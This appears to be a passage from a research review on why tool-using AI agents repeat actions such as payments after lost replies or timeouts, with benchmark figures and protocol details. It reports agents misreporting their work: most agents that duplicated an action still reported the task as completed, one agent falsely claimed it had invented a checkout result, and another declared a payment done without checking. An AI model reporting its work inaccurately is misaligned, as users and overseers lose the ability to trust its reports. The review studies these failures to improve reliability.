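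Software often waits longer before each retry, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. This keeps retries from overloading a failing service, but it doesn't prevent double payments. In Li's experiments, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when software retried automatically with growing waits. The software repeated requests before the model could check anything.

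An agent that reaches its retry limit should report that the outcome is unknown, not that the payment failed. The right limit depends on the error. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, treats one explicit error from a read-only file system as enough evidence to stop. For a lost connection, it requires three failures in a row, because a temporary fault in the experiment produces the same error twice before clearing. These thresholds are rules for the experiment, not general recommendations.

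Idempotency keys prevent duplicates only if the service checks them. In *UndoBench* (2026), blind retries after a lost reply caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching a key to every request that changed something reduced this only to 45%, because six of the nine endpoints ignored the keys. The other three, which tracked keys, produced no duplicates.

The key also has to stay the same when an operation is repeated. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) let a small model, gpt-oss-20b, choose its own keys in 17 test cases. It often gave a repeated operation a new key, and the number of harmful recoveries barely changed. Software could instead derive the key from the content of the request, but then two separate £80 deposits for two rooms might look like a repeat. It seems safer for the software around the model to create one key for each intended payment and reuse it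 for any retry.

### What the Model Context Protocol provides

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The Model Context Protocol (2025) includes a progress token, which links each progress report to its request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) treats notifications as messages that the receiver must not answer. Progress reports can show that a payment is under way, but if they stop, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through.

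Glama's *MCP Specification 2025-11-25* (2025), a third-party summary, describes an experimental feature called tasks. The feature lets an agent check the status of a long-running request and collect the result later, as long as the agent knows which task to ask about.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to connect one call with another now creates a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. If the reply containing the handle is lost, the agent has nothing to pass back. A key that the agent's software creates before the first attempt doesn't have this problem.

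A server can also mark a tool as idempotent, but Li, citing a 2025 version of MCP, describes the mark as only advisory. Li proposes adding a standard parameter for request keys, a status query for every action that changes something, and published limits on delays.

### How often agents repeat an action

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. The instructions normally asked the models to perform each action exactly once. When an action had succeeded but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the first request was still in progress, even the strongest models duplicated it in 56%.

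Some agents waited before resending, but not long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute and then resent a delayed request produced a duplicate. If an email goes out 90 seconds after the request and the list of sent mail runs two minutes behind, the email appears on the list three and a half minutes after the request. An agent that waits two minutes to allow for the lag may therefore still check too early.

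Li then gave four of the models the same services, except that every action not already safe to repeat now accepted a request key.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates with ordinary tools | Duplicates when keys were available |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It succeeded, but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| It succeeded after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
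| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents attached keys in 98% of runs without further prompting. They sent 432 delayed requests again with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates of delayed requests came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key.

A status query can do harm if it gives outdated information. The strongest models duplicated non-idempotent actions in 28% to 31% of runs when they could check an action's status, but in 13% when they could not. When they could not check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew the true status and normally answered. A real user may not be as well informed.

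In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so its user would have had little reason to check for one.

In other experiments, stronger models were not always careful. Lia and Dipta (*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, 2026) tested 16 models on AppWorld tasks in which an action returned an error that left it unclear whether the action had taken effect. With this fault, Claude Fable 5.1's completion rate fell only from 96.6% to 96.2%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 92.5% to 79.1%. On average, agents mishandled the fault in up to 49.7% of runs. About two-fifths of those runs produced a duplicate, and in about half, the app refused the repeated action.

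These experiments all create faults on purpose, but Trofimov and Novikov studied faults that arose naturally in 13,988 AppWorld runs, where agents write blocks of code that may perform several actions. In 1,897 cases, a block failed after at least one call that would change something, and in 70.6% of those cases the agents issued the calls again. From a sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of confirmed partial failures led to a harmful recovery. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample duplicated something, such as an order. Most of the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

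The tool's silence only partly explains these repeats. The agent receives an error instead of a list of what succeeded, but a code error often identifies the line that failed, so the agent could sometimes infer that the earlier lines had run.

### Whether clearer replies help

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of outcome reports. It separately varied whether a database change had succeeded and whether the agent's record said it had. When the change was in place, agents completed 49% of tasks with a success report and 38% with a failure report. When it was missing, they completed 28% with a success report and 45% with a failure report. Agents therefore did better with accurate reports than with false ones, but the experiment did not test agents that received no report.

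When the record showed that a request had succeeded, the agents still repeated it in 53% of runs if the change was missing and in 10% if it was there.

Small differences in wording can also matter. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models the correct key for a timed-out request along with an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose the correct key. In Li's experiments, removing statements about delays from the tool descriptions raised duplicates from 22% to 34%, but adding a warning that an action was not safe to repeat didn't reduce them.

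Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combined a status check, a key, growing waits and a limit of one retry. In a customer-activation task with the most frequent faults, this combination reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20%. But they had told the comparison agent to retry without checking, so the improvement over an agent with ordinary instructions would probably be smaller.

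### Repeats after the tool has answered

Better replies from tools can't prevent every repeated call, because agents also repeat calls that the tool has already answered. For *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), researchers collected cases in which web agents kept clicking the same element, and checked by hand that the website was not at fault. Because the researchers selected cases that contained repeats, the sample doesn't show how common the problem is.

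Other agents seem to lose track of information they have already received. *MEMTRACK* (2025) reports 20% redundancy in agents' tool calls and describes an agent that opened the same support ticket on its 8th and 25th calls. Agents tended to repeat calls like this after a gap of three or more turns. Checking the ticket again may be worthwhile if it could have changed.

Published rates of redundancy depend heavily on what researchers count. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a small model answered questions from GAIA, a test set for AI assistants, and a judge model labelled 61% of its calls removable, including calls that added no information and calls that could have been merged with a neighbouring one. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) counted only exact repeats. On one set of office tasks, these made up 16.2% of calls when agents could use only separate tools, and 4.0% when they could also write shell commands.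 But one shell command can contain several repeated operations, so the lower figure may partly reflect how the researchers counted.

In a case from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a checkout and correctly reported that the customer had earned 155 loyalty points. When the simulated user pressed it for timestamps and other details that the tools had not returned, the agent wrongly said it had made up the result and repeated the checkout, which doubled the points. This doesn't show that the agent distrusted the tool, since it may just have given in to the user. None of these studies measured anything comparable to trust in a tool.

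An agent can also fail to check a result when it should. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked "Pay" and the tool returned instructions for viewing the result. Without viewing it, the agent reported that the payment had gone through, but the page still showed the payment form.

In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a change in training reduced repeated information-gathering from 13.5% of calls to 1.0%. Software can also alert an agent when it repeats itself, and *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) offers preliminary evidence from a small sample that this can help. Its results favour waiting for three identical calls before intervening, to give the agent a chance to correct itself. That delay may suit repeated searches, but an agent paying for a hotel could pay twice before its third request triggers the alert.
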